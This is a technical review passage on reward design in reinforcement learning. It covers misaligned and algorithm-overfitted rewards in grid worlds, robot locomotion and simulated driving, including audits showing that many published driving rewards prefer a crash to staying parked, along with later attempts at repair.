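Rewarding each action with its exact advantage would do less harm, because the agent would get its highest possible return, zero, by taking the best action every time. In Knox's version for his grid with a goal cell, a move towards the goal earns 0 and any other move earns -1. The agent reaches the goal, but Knox still calls the reward misaligned because the return counts wrong moves instead of time. The reward also becomes wrong if the goal moves or if the designer was mistaken about the route. Adding 1 to every number produces the reward that keeps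 an agent stepping back and forth forever, with 1 for a move towards the goal and 0 for any other. People who reward correct actions are likely to make this change without noticing, since few would give a correct action a reward of zero.

Ho and colleagues' data contain both patterns. Fifteen of their 39 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, which resembles an advantage with a constant added. Another 16 judged the type of tile the dog stepped onto, so a dog that walked the wrong way along the path still got a reward, which is closer to ranking states. Booth and colleagues' study could not have revealed this split, because participants entered one number per condition in the notebook and none for actions, so nobody could write an advantage. The format may also have encouraged ranking. Repeating the study with a reward for each action would show how much of the 83%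 was due to the format.

Researchers could test whether a designer is writing values or rewards by changing the rules while keeping the metric. Suppose the agent could eat while thirsty. Thirst would then have no effect on its prospects, so a designer who had been writing values should stop rewarding the agent for not being thirsty. A designer who had been writing the goal would have no reason to change the reward function, because the goal is still to avoid hunger.

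Designers who confuse value with reward would drop the bonus for drinking, but so would those who understand the difference and added it as a deliberate hint, so this experiment would not separate the two groups. Asking participants to predict behaviour might separate them. Researchers could show participants their own reward function beside two runs, one in which the agent travels and one in which it only drinks, and ask which gets more reward. Someone who added a hint on purpose and understood the risk should answer correctly, at least when the gap is large. Laypeople can do something similar in simple cases. Rani and colleagues gave 15 people a reward function and three videos, and the participants picked the behaviour it would produce 91% of the time. If experts do as well with their own reward functions, having them add up the reward for a few runs before training may be enough to fix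 the problem.

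## Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

A reward function can encode the task correctly and still be of little use with some learning algorithms. Designers who work by trial and error usually test with one algorithm, so the final reward may suit that algorithm and few others. Knox and colleagues raised this concern in their review of driving research. They also suspected that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward. Booth and colleagues defined the problem and tried to measure it.

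### What counts as overfitting

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Booth and colleagues put learning contexts in the place of examples. Let M(τ) be the task metric's score for a run τ, D the whole range of contexts, and D₁ the few contexts in which the designer tested the reward. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

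E[M(τ) | r₁, D₁] > E[M(τ) | r₂, D₁]

E[M(τ) | r₁, D] < E[M(τ) | r₂, D]

Each term is the average score of agents trained on that reward in those contexts. r₁ produces better agents than r₂ in the contexts the designer tried, but worse agents across the full range of contexts. D₁ corresponds to the training set and D to the test set.

The analogy is imperfect. Statisticians usually assume that training examples are independent draws from the population they care about. Booth and colleagues concede that a designer's contexts are not independent, because someone who has just tried a reward with one algorithm will probably try it next with the same algorithm and different settings. There is also no natural population of learning contexts, so somebody has to decide which algorithms belong in D and how much weight each one gets, and the answer can change with that decision. An image classifier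 that works only on its training images is useless, but an engineer who needs a single trained robot loses nothing if the reward would have failed with an algorithm nobody plans to use.

The definition also doesn't distinguish degrees of overfitting. Singh and colleagues' optimal reward, computed for one context, counts as overfit if another reward does even slightly better across the whole range of contexts.

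### Thousands of rewards, several learners

Booth and colleagues first looked for overfitting by computer alone, on the food-and-water grid. They gave each of the reward function's four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the combinations that clearly encouraged the agent to stay at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with learning rates, which set how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, of 0.05 and 0.25.

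The comparison between algorithms used a smaller set of 107 rewards because neural networks take minutes to train. The experts wrote these rewards during their sessions, and all were valid at least in the easy layouts. The algorithms were Q-learning and DDQN, which estimate the value of each action, and PPO and A2C, which also adjust the policy directly. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes.

Some rewards worked in one context and failed in another. The reward [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1] penalises every condition except being neither hungry nor thirsty. In 1,000 further training runs at each discount factor γ, agents were free of hunger for about 47 steps per episode at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99. A likely reason is that a penalty of 1 per step adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 but to −100 at γ = 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they have to fall much further at γ = 0.99, and until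 they do, the least-tried action keeps having the highest estimate.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 steps without hunger per episode. With A2C it scored 107, or about one such step every 47 episodes. The total does not show whether the A2C agents stayed at the water to collect 0.2 per step or learned nothing.

Another reward, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], shows the learning algorithm's effect more clearly. It scored roughly 300,000 with Q-learning and 60,000 with A2C. This reward is the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 10.5 and lowered by 0.5, so it describes the same task. Yet A2C, like PPO, did best on the plain metric, so the fault must lie in how A2C handles large rewards. Larger rewards lead to larger updates and outweigh the small fixed bonus that A2C and PPO agents received for varying their actions.

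To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards in each context and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of rewards and checks whether two contexts put them in the same order. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. A value of 0.07 means the rankings from two contexts agree on the order of 53.5% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while 0.25 means they agree on 62.5%.

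| Rewards | Contexts compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

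Only PPO and A2C, which are closely related, show much agreement. With 107 rewards, chance can move tau by about 0.13 in either direction, so the other five values in that group could reflect a weak relation or none.

### How much of this is noise

Low values of tau could also mean that the rankings are unreliable. Each ranking rests on ten agents per reward, and if a second batch of ten in the same context would have produced a different order, rankings from different contexts could not agree well either. Ranking the rewards twice in one context, with new agents the second time, and computing tau between the two rankings would test this, but neither the paper nor its appendices report such a baseline. The researchers published their data, so someone could approximate it by splitting each reward's ten agents into two groups of five and comparing the resulting rankings.

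The results they do report appear very noisy. When they trained 30 more agents on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] with each algorithm, the DDQN average fell from 232,055 to about 139,000 and the A2C average rose from 107 to about 15,000. The gap is still ninefold, but the first estimate was far too high. Overestimates are expected when researchers pick out the most extreme of many results.

The search for the best reward had the same problem. When each reward was tested with ten agents, every discount factor had a different winner. Booth and colleagues retested the leading rewards with 1,000 agents, and in 16 of 18 comparisons the winner for a setting beat a leading reward from another setting. The two exceptions weaken the claim that the best reward depends on the discount factor. The winner at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], also beat the original winners at γ = 0.8, by about 107,000 to 88,000,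 and at γ = 0.5, by about 101,000 to 99,000. This reward is also the plain metric on a different scale. The result for learning rates held up better. At a rate of 0.25, this reward scored about 54,000 against 77,000 for [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05], but at 0.05 it won by about 98,000 to 87,000.

Tau can also be low because most rewards are about equally good. Suppose 95% of rewards work well in both contexts, with no consistent ranking among them, and the other 5% fail in both. Only the 9.5% of pairs that mix a good reward with a bad one have a consistent order, so tau is about 0.1, even though the same rewards fail in both contexts.

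The discount factor helps define the task, so some reversals between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 may also occur because a reward function fails to encode the task at one of the two values. Removing obviously bad rewards did not rule this out.

The retests show that changing the algorithm or settings can ruin a particular reward. Without the missing baseline, they can't support the stronger claim that a reward's rank in one context barely predicts its rank in another.

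### Whether the experts overfitted

Booth and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the 30 observed sessions. They trained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, any of the other rewards beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) met this criterion. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 47% to 84%.

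Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the draft, so much of the drop in score may come from the hundredfold increase in scale. Reward scaling was one of the learner's settings, so one could equally say that P20 chose a setting that suits only some learners.

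The criterion does not match the formal definition, under which an overfit reward must do better than the alternative in the designer's own context. The researchers discarded each participant's algorithm and settings and never checked whether this was true. Some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse reward after a lucky training run.

The criterion is also easy to meet. If three algorithms independently ranked four rewards (about as many as a typical participant tried) and every difference counted, a randomly chosen reward would meet it 63 times in 64, whenever it failed to rank first under all three. The threshold lowers that figure by an unknown amount, but noise raises it, since an average over ten agents can be wrong by much more than 20,000.

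An appendix to the paper applies a more demanding test, comparing rewards by their average score over the three algorithms. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. The share is half if we exclude the two who had tried only one reward and so could not have failed. One of the 11 was P28, whose submitted reward penalised being fed but thirsty. That reward averaged 8,793, while an earlier draft without this penalty averaged 35,367. So about half of these experts passed over a reward of their own that would have worked better across common algorithms, though it is less clear why.

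### Reward weights and settings in robotics

Results on other tasks are similar, though less stark. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They paired one learner setting with one reward weight at a time, tried 100 values of each, and averaged the results of ten agents per combination. The best weight for distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the learner's settings, the best weight for velocity depended on them less, and the best weight for tilting hardly at all. Some weights did badly whatever the settings, so a reward can be bad across contexts even when the best reward differs between them, as in the example of the 5% above.

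The researchers also ran automated searches for reward weights and learner settings, separately and together. On a simulated humanoid meant to travel as far as possible, PPO scored 4,196 with the defaults, 4,464 with new weights, 4,826 with new settings and 5,433 with both. On easier tasks, the combined search mostly brought no further gain. Booth and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson for automated methods, which usually choose a reward and then keep it fixed while tuning everything else. Methods of searching for rewards can depend just as much on their context. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices and found that most gave no consistent benefit across tasks and methods.

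Engineers who train walking robots have mostly used PPO, which learns quickly when a computer simulates thousands of robots at once. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster algorithm of the same name that stores experience and learns from it repeatedly. On an existing reward for a simulated G1 humanoid robot, PPO learned a natural walk, while FastTD3 learned a gait with abrupt arm movements that the researchers considered unfit for a real robot. They strengthened the reward's penalties until FastTD3 learned to walk smoothly. When they trained PPO on the new reward, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. They think this happened because engineers had tuned the existing rewards for PPO.

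Each reward thus worked better for the algorithm it was tuned on, which is consistent with overfitting. But the evidence is four gaits judged by eye, without a score for how usable each one was. The original reward may also have been incomplete. If its designers never wanted abrupt arm movements, they should have penalised them more heavily, but they had no occasion to notice the problem while they trained only with PPO.

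Some of the same researchers later tried to avoid the problem with simpler rewards. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), they note that rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms. They used fewer than ten, adding a term only when they found it necessary, and aimed for nearly the same reward across algorithms and robots. The terms worked with PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC on two humanoids. This suggests that short rewards carry over better than long ones, but they did not test a long reward under the same conditions. They had also improved the algorithms and made the penalties grow during training, either of which could have helped.

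### A driving reward that failed at a larger batch size

The clearest case in a realistic system comes from simulated driving. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared two rewards for cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One came from an earlier system called Roach and adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, with hand-written rules to determine the desired values. The other rewards only progress along the route:

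r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 but drops below 1 when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, and T subtracts a further point for collisions and for running red lights.

The researchers trained both with PPO and changed only the mini-batch size, the number of samples the algorithm averages for each update. They evaluated the results with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The table gives means and standard deviations over five training runs.

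| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Both halves of the formal definition hold here. Roach's reward is better at a batch size of 256, but its average across the two batch sizes, weighted equally, is 18, well below the simpler reward's 29.5. At 1,024, agents trained on Roach's reward often did not drive, because a stationary car still earns a good reward for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth the updates and make it harder for PPO to move away from this behavior. Undertraining may also have contributed. The researchers enlarged the batches by collecting four times as much data per round, so with the same total data PPO would have had only a quarter as many rounds. By the end, the agents had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. However,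 agents trained on the simpler reward did improve under the same conditions.

Batch size matters because large batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. With the simpler reward, Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million samples to 300 million, and the score rose from 31 to 64. They think that earlier teams may have stayed with small datasets because larger batches ruined their results. If so, a poor match between reward and batch size made PPO itself look unable to scale. Earlier researchers had also concluded that simple rewards give too little guidance in traffic, but here that held only at a batch size of 256, not at 1,024.

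The simpler reward depends on its context too. It has no term for arriving sooner, because the researchers rely on the discount factor for that. When they moved to nuPlan, a simulator in which every drive lasts 15 seconds, they had to add a bonus for each moment without a serious infraction, since a car that had finished its route could earn no more reward. They also chose PPO partly because it learns from sums of rewards over time, and they warn that algorithms such as SAC, none of which they tested, might struggle with so little guidance.

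### What this does to comparisons between algorithms

Researchers usually compare algorithms by training them on the same reward, but Knox and colleagues point out that this favours whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning the reward. In the humanoid example, PPO produced the better walk on one reward and FastTD3 did on the other. For most of their other experiments, the FastTD3 researchers kept the reward tuned for PPO, so any bias there probably worked against their own algorithm. A team that tunes a reward on its new method and then trains an older method on it for comparison creates the opposite bias, and readers cannot detect it unless the team describes how it arrived at the reward.

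Ablation studies are open to the same error. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of an algorithm and retrain to see whether the component helped. Booth and colleagues note that if someone tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop simply because the reward no longer fits the algorithm. A different reward might have worked just as well without the component. The problem is worse when the reward is also the measure of success, as it often is, because researchers then have no measure independent of the tuning to check the result against.

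### Writing the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose that designers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers already treat the discount factor this way when they train with a lower value than the one they use to judge the result. Knox and colleagues had similarly advised designers who use shaping to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return under both.

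A comparison of algorithms could train each one on a reward tuned for it, then judge them all by the problem's own reward. Each algorithm would need the same amount of tuning. Otherwise, one could win because its team tried 50 rewards while another team tried four. Dierkes and colleagues did roughly this. They fixed an objective for each task, such as landing time or distance travelled, used a search to adjust the training reward for each algorithm, and judged every agent by the objective.

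Under the proposal, people could still overfit a training reward, but this would do much less harm because nobody would mistake that reward for the definition of the task. The proposal takes more work, since every new algorithm needs its own tuning. It also requires a problem reward that people trust. Driving researchers who use CARLA have an agreed score, but the FastTD3 team judged their robot's walk by eye and would have to turn "natural" into a number before they could write a problem reward.

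## What published driving rewards prefer

Knox and colleagues first released their audit of driving rewards in 2021 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen were all the papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 to study closely and asked their authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a reason to look more closely.

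| Check | Sign of a problem | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides the agent's behaviour, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Fault |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | Fault |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents behave badly in a way the reward encourages | Fault |
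| Missing terms | No term measures an outcome that people care about | Warning |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the length of a time step | Warning |

### A crash or a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared two trips that everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. A reward function "prefers" the trip with the higher return. The researchers could make the comparison for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible), and seven of the nine reward functions preferred the trip with the crash.

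One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. Its reward at each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each term measures a change since the previous step, so its sum over a whole trip is the net change. The table gives the result for a 1 km route, assuming the car hits something at 60 km/h, is wrecked and ends up in the other lane.

| Term | Weight | Crash after 500 m | Parked |
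|---|---|---|---|
| d, distance gained in metres | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| v, speed in km/h | 0.05 | 3 | 0 |
| c, collision damage from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| s, overlap with the pavement | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| o, overlap with the other lane | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Return** | | **501** | **0** |

The penalty for moving fully into the other lane is 100,000 times the penalty for wrecking the car. Even if the damage weight were a million times larger, the penalty for the wreck would be only 20 points, and crashing would still score far higher because the car earns a point for every metre it drives. A penalty of 600 would be enough to make crashing the worse option on this route, but not on a 2 km route, where the car earns 1,000 points before crashing at the halfway mark. The limits on P23's reward in the food-and-water grid depended on distance for the same reason.

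The next table splits the crash return for all nine rewards into what the car collects before the crash and what it loses in the crash.

| Task and year | Collected on the way | Lost in the crash | Crash return | Parked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 532,980 | 0 |
| City driving, 2018 | 18,000 | 1,100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Highway driving, 2019 | 684 | 10 | 674 | 0 |
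| Roundabout, 2019 | 612.5 | 11 | 601.5 | −50 |
| City driving, 2020 | 600 | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| City driving, 2017 (CARLA) | 503 | 2 | 501 | 0 |
| Planned manoeuvres, 2020 | 225 | 50 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −0.1 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through crowds, 2019 | −16 | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 |

Knox and colleagues report a crash return of −515.71 for the last reward, but this figure omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their later results and the table include that part.

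The seven rewards that fail all give the car points while it drives, whereas the two that pass subtract a little at each step. The failing rewards also penalize crashes only lightly. In the roundabout task, a car at 5 m/s earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it recovers the points lost in a crash in about a quarter of a second.

A safe arrival earns the most under all nine rewards, so a trained car will not necessarily seek out a crash. Under the seven failing rewards, a safe arrival earns roughly two to three times as much as a crash. The order of the two bad outcomes matters when the car cannot yet drive reliably, because these seven rewards then favour setting off anyway.

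Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds, route lengths and time limits, and they expected other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results. The reward for planned manoeuvres may be an exception. Under this reward, the agent sets its own target speed and loses points for missing it. Knox and colleagues assumed that the parked car keeps a target of 60 km/h, so it loses about 6,000 points over six minutes. If the agent could lower the target almost to zero, the parked car would score about 2,290, mostly for keeping its distance from other vehicles. It would then score higher than the crash, but also higher than a safe arrival, which scores 550.

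### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below a parked car and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the point at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this point satisfies

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(idle)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives

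p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose a successful trip returns 10, a crash −50 and a parked car 0. Then p = 50/60 = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car covers five full trips and half of another per crash, which makes 55 km per collision. In general,

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

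Below this crash rate, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. The seven failing rewards have no such threshold. They favour driving even if every trip ends in a crash, because driving returns more than staying parked whether or not the car crashes.

For the intersection reward, p is 0.835, which allows a crash in one of six crossings. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so this works out to 0.11 km per collision. The reward for driving through crowds allows a crash in one of 26 trips of 40 m, or 1.02 km per collision.

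Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human drivers. In the United States, 16- and 17-year-olds have the most police-reported crashes per kilometre, and drinking over the legal limit multiplies a driver's risk by an estimated 37. All nine rewards allow more crashes per kilometre than a drunk driver of that age would have. The strictest, the one for driving in crowds, allows about 2,000 times as many.

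The comparison with drunk teenagers is rough, because police reports miss many minor collisions while a simulator can count every contact, and because any driver would hit more things per kilometre in a crowd than on an ordinary road. The per-trip figures avoid these problems, and nobody would accept a crash in one of 26 trips, let alone one in six.

The accepted risk also depends on the time limit, because a parked car keeps losing points until time runs out. The intersection figures assume a limit of 20 seconds, but the same paper used 60 seconds when other objects blocked the car's view. With the longer limit and the other assumptions unchanged, the parked car returns −3 instead of −1, and crossing scores better on average than staying parked unless more than about one in three crossings ends in a crash. With a limit above about 200 seconds, even crashing would score better than staying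 parked. Knox and colleagues suspect that most designers set time limits only to make training feasible, so few would expect them to affect safety.

### Missing terms, overlapping terms and missing details

If a reward has no term for an outcome, it gives the agent no incentive to seek or avoid that outcome. A car rewarded for progress but not penalised for discomfort may accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers ill. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward might measure: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. They don't report how many rewards omit at least one of these, but they reprint the formulas of the ten they studied closely. None has a term for fuel, and only two penalise running a red light. Such omissions are not always faults, since a reward for driving on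 a race track doesn't need a red-light penalty.

Adding terms creates a different problem, because they can overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. The 2018 city-driving reward has a similar overlap. It subtracts 100 points once for hitting a pedestrian, and 100 points every tenth of a second while any part of the car is in the opposite lane. In the table, 1,000 of the 1,100 points lost in a crash come from one second in the opposite lane.

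Even a single term can be hard to write. Knox and colleagues tried measuring progress as the share of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. Under this measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never sets off on the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second car because it never leaves them stranded.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time steps and the conditions that end a run. For the highway paper, even the first author did not know how long a time step lasted in simulated time. Such details can change how a reward function ranks driving behavior. If a designer halves the time step without adjusting the reward, a car that earns points at every step earns twice as much per second, while the penalty for a crash stays the same.

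Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also tend to have worse rewards, but they did not test this. The only fully described reward, the 2018 city-driving one, still prefers the crash, although the full description lets readers find this fault without writing to anyone.

### Objections to the audit

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that if the penalty for crashing is too large, a car that still drives badly may learn not to move, and then never get the practice it needs. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that two algorithms trained on rewards made up only of penalties produced cars that hardly moved. But those rewards gave nothing for progress, so the result doesn't show that a car would also stop if a large crash penalty were combined with a reward for arriving.

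Knox and colleagues reply that staying still may be the correct choice for such a car, because it is not yet safe enough to drive. Lowering the crash penalty to keep it moving changes the task to suit a poor driver, and the designer would have to raise the penalty again as the car improved. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small crash penalty that rises to its true value during training, but they tested neither approach.

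Starting from a competent policy has since become common. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that first train a model to imitate human drivers and then improve it, often with reinforcement learning. A policy that already drives well should be less likely to learn to stay parked, which weakens the case for small crash penalties.

Even in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, a faulty reward makes the research harder to interpret. Most of the papers Knox and colleagues studied that used shaping judged their agents by measures other than the return. When such an agent crashes often, readers cannot tell whether it learned badly or learned exactly what the reward encouraged. Knox and colleagues make an exception for the racing game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. Without that game, six of eight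 rewards fail.

The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to learning rather than part of the task, at least when each trip has an end. But the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, so it is worth checking whether including it changes the results.

The seven failing rewards still fail with discounting, because the crash comes at the end of the trip and its penalty shrinks more than the points the car earns on the way. At γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for about a twentieth of its full size. Discounting changes the intersection result slightly, from one crash in six crossings to about one in eight.

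### Whether practice has changed

Later reviews describe much the same kind of reward. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) found that researchers commonly added up weighted terms, most often for collisions and speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most papers still summed their terms. It cites 12 papers with a flat penalty for any collision, which penalizes a slow bump as much as a fast collision with a pedestrian. It also cites nine that left out comfort. None of the rewards it reviewed adapted to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

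*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes this review as confirming the audit. That is fair for how researchers build rewards, but not for how many rewards prefer a crash, because the 2024 review repeats that result without calculating returns for other papers. It also covers at least six of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues audited. No later review seems to have repeated the calculation on a new sample.

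The 2024 review also found no method for validating rewards apart from the eight checks, some of which are, according to the review, impractical to apply by hand. Comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic, but ruling out every behaviour that a driving reward might encourage by accident is hard. Software can handle some of the harder cases. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to model the reward and the car together and search for situations that break a stated rule, such as that no reward should increase once the car is in an unsafe situation. Designers can then correct the reward before training.

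*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), the largest recent review, covers about 100 papers that used CARLA. According to its lists, about 70 papers had a reward term for collisions, 60 for speed and nearly 40 for distance from the lane centre. Only seven had one for breaking traffic rules and four for jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that make a ride uncomfortable. About half of the papers used the return to measure performance, so a fault in the reward would also distort their results. Only 11 reported CARLA's driving score, the closest thing these researchers have to a common task metric.

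### Attempts to repair the reward

Some researchers have redesigned their rewards in response to the audit. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) were concerned about a car blocked by an obstacle. If the car loses points for waiting and the obstacle never moves, it may score higher by driving into the obstacle. The roundabout reward in the audit has this fault, since it deducts one point per second of waiting and 10 or 11 points for a crash.

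Their new reward has no penalty for running out of time. It penalizes faster collisions more heavily and adds a risk term that penalizes the car for getting too close to other vehicles or obstacles. They tested the reward with and without the risk term at simulated intersections without traffic lights.

| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with risk term | Off-road without risk term | Off-road with risk term |
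|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The risk term reduced collisions by 21 percentage points on average, though more cars left the road. With it, the cars still crashed in about 20% to 39% of runs, depending on traffic.

The new reward may not fully solve the original problem either. Under its published weights, a stationary car still loses 0.125 points per step for being below its desired speed, while a car that hits an obstacle at a crawl loses 25 points. If the run lasts long enough, a car that waits for more than 200 steps would therefore lose more points than it would by crashing. A car that crashes at its desired speed of 4 m/s loses about 42 points, which it regains in about 63 steps of driving.

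Other recent rewards have similar weaknesses. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from an existing reward that deducts 200 points for a crash and gives a car at 8 m/s about 7.9 points per step, so about 25 steps of driving offset a crash. It adds a 200-point penalty for every step on which a collision is close. If a crash follows ten such steps, the total penalty is 2,200 points, which about 280 steps of driving would offset. This is a large improvement, but a long enough trip would still outweigh the crash. CaRL's route-completion reward has been successful in training, but it also fails the check, because a crash halfway through the route returns about 49 points and a parked car returns none.

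*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives collisions a large penalty so that avoiding them "dominates all other driving objectives". A fixed penalty added to the other rewards, however large, cannot guarantee this if the car can keep earning points for as long as it drives.

These examples show that the fault has persisted since the audit, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of recent rewards would fail. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still describes driving rewards as generally hand-crafted from expert intuition.

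*Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes an algorithm that estimates a separate return for each objective, instead of summing them, and ranks the objectives by priority. It first discards actions that do clearly worse on a high-priority objective such as safety, then compares the rest on lower-priority ones. Progress therefore cannot make up for a clearly higher risk of collision. The algorithm treats small differences as ties, because under a strict ranking a tiny gain in clearance would outweigh any amount of progress and the car might never move. In CARLA, this method produced more successful trips and fewer collisions than standard versions of the same algorithm.

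### Benchmark scores as rewards

A larger change is that some researchers now train directly on the score that a benchmark uses to rank driving systems. As Yang and colleagues describe, this is one common form of reward for models that have already learned to drive by imitation, alongside hand-weighted sums and learned rewards. One such score is the PDM score from the NAVSIM benchmark. *NoRD* (2026), which uses it as part of its reward, gives the formula:

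PDM = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

All five parts lie between 0 and 1. NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress. A crash that sets NC to 0 makes the whole score 0, however far the car has driven. A stationary car loses only the points for progress, so it can score up to 7/12. The score therefore correctly ranks such a crash below a parked car.

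The score can still reward risky driving. A perfect drive scores 1, a crash 0 and a parked car 7/12, so driving has a higher expected score than staying parked as long as fewer than five in 12 drives end in a crash and the rest are perfect. Raising progress from 90% to 100% adds about 0.04 to the score, enough to offset a 4% risk of a crash if nothing else changes. Because the terms are multiplied, progress can't make up for a crash on the same drive, but progress on other drives can.

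The PDM score also lacks terms for following commands and obeying the law. *DriveReward* (2026) tests a reward that adds a score for each, both predicted by a learned model.

A benchmark score may also need changes before it is safe to train on. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but only at three and five seconds. A model could score well while swerving between those two moments, so the researchers checked the path at every second during training and kept the original score for evaluation. This follows the advice to define the reward twice, and readers can see how the two versions differ.

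## Guidance mixed into the goal

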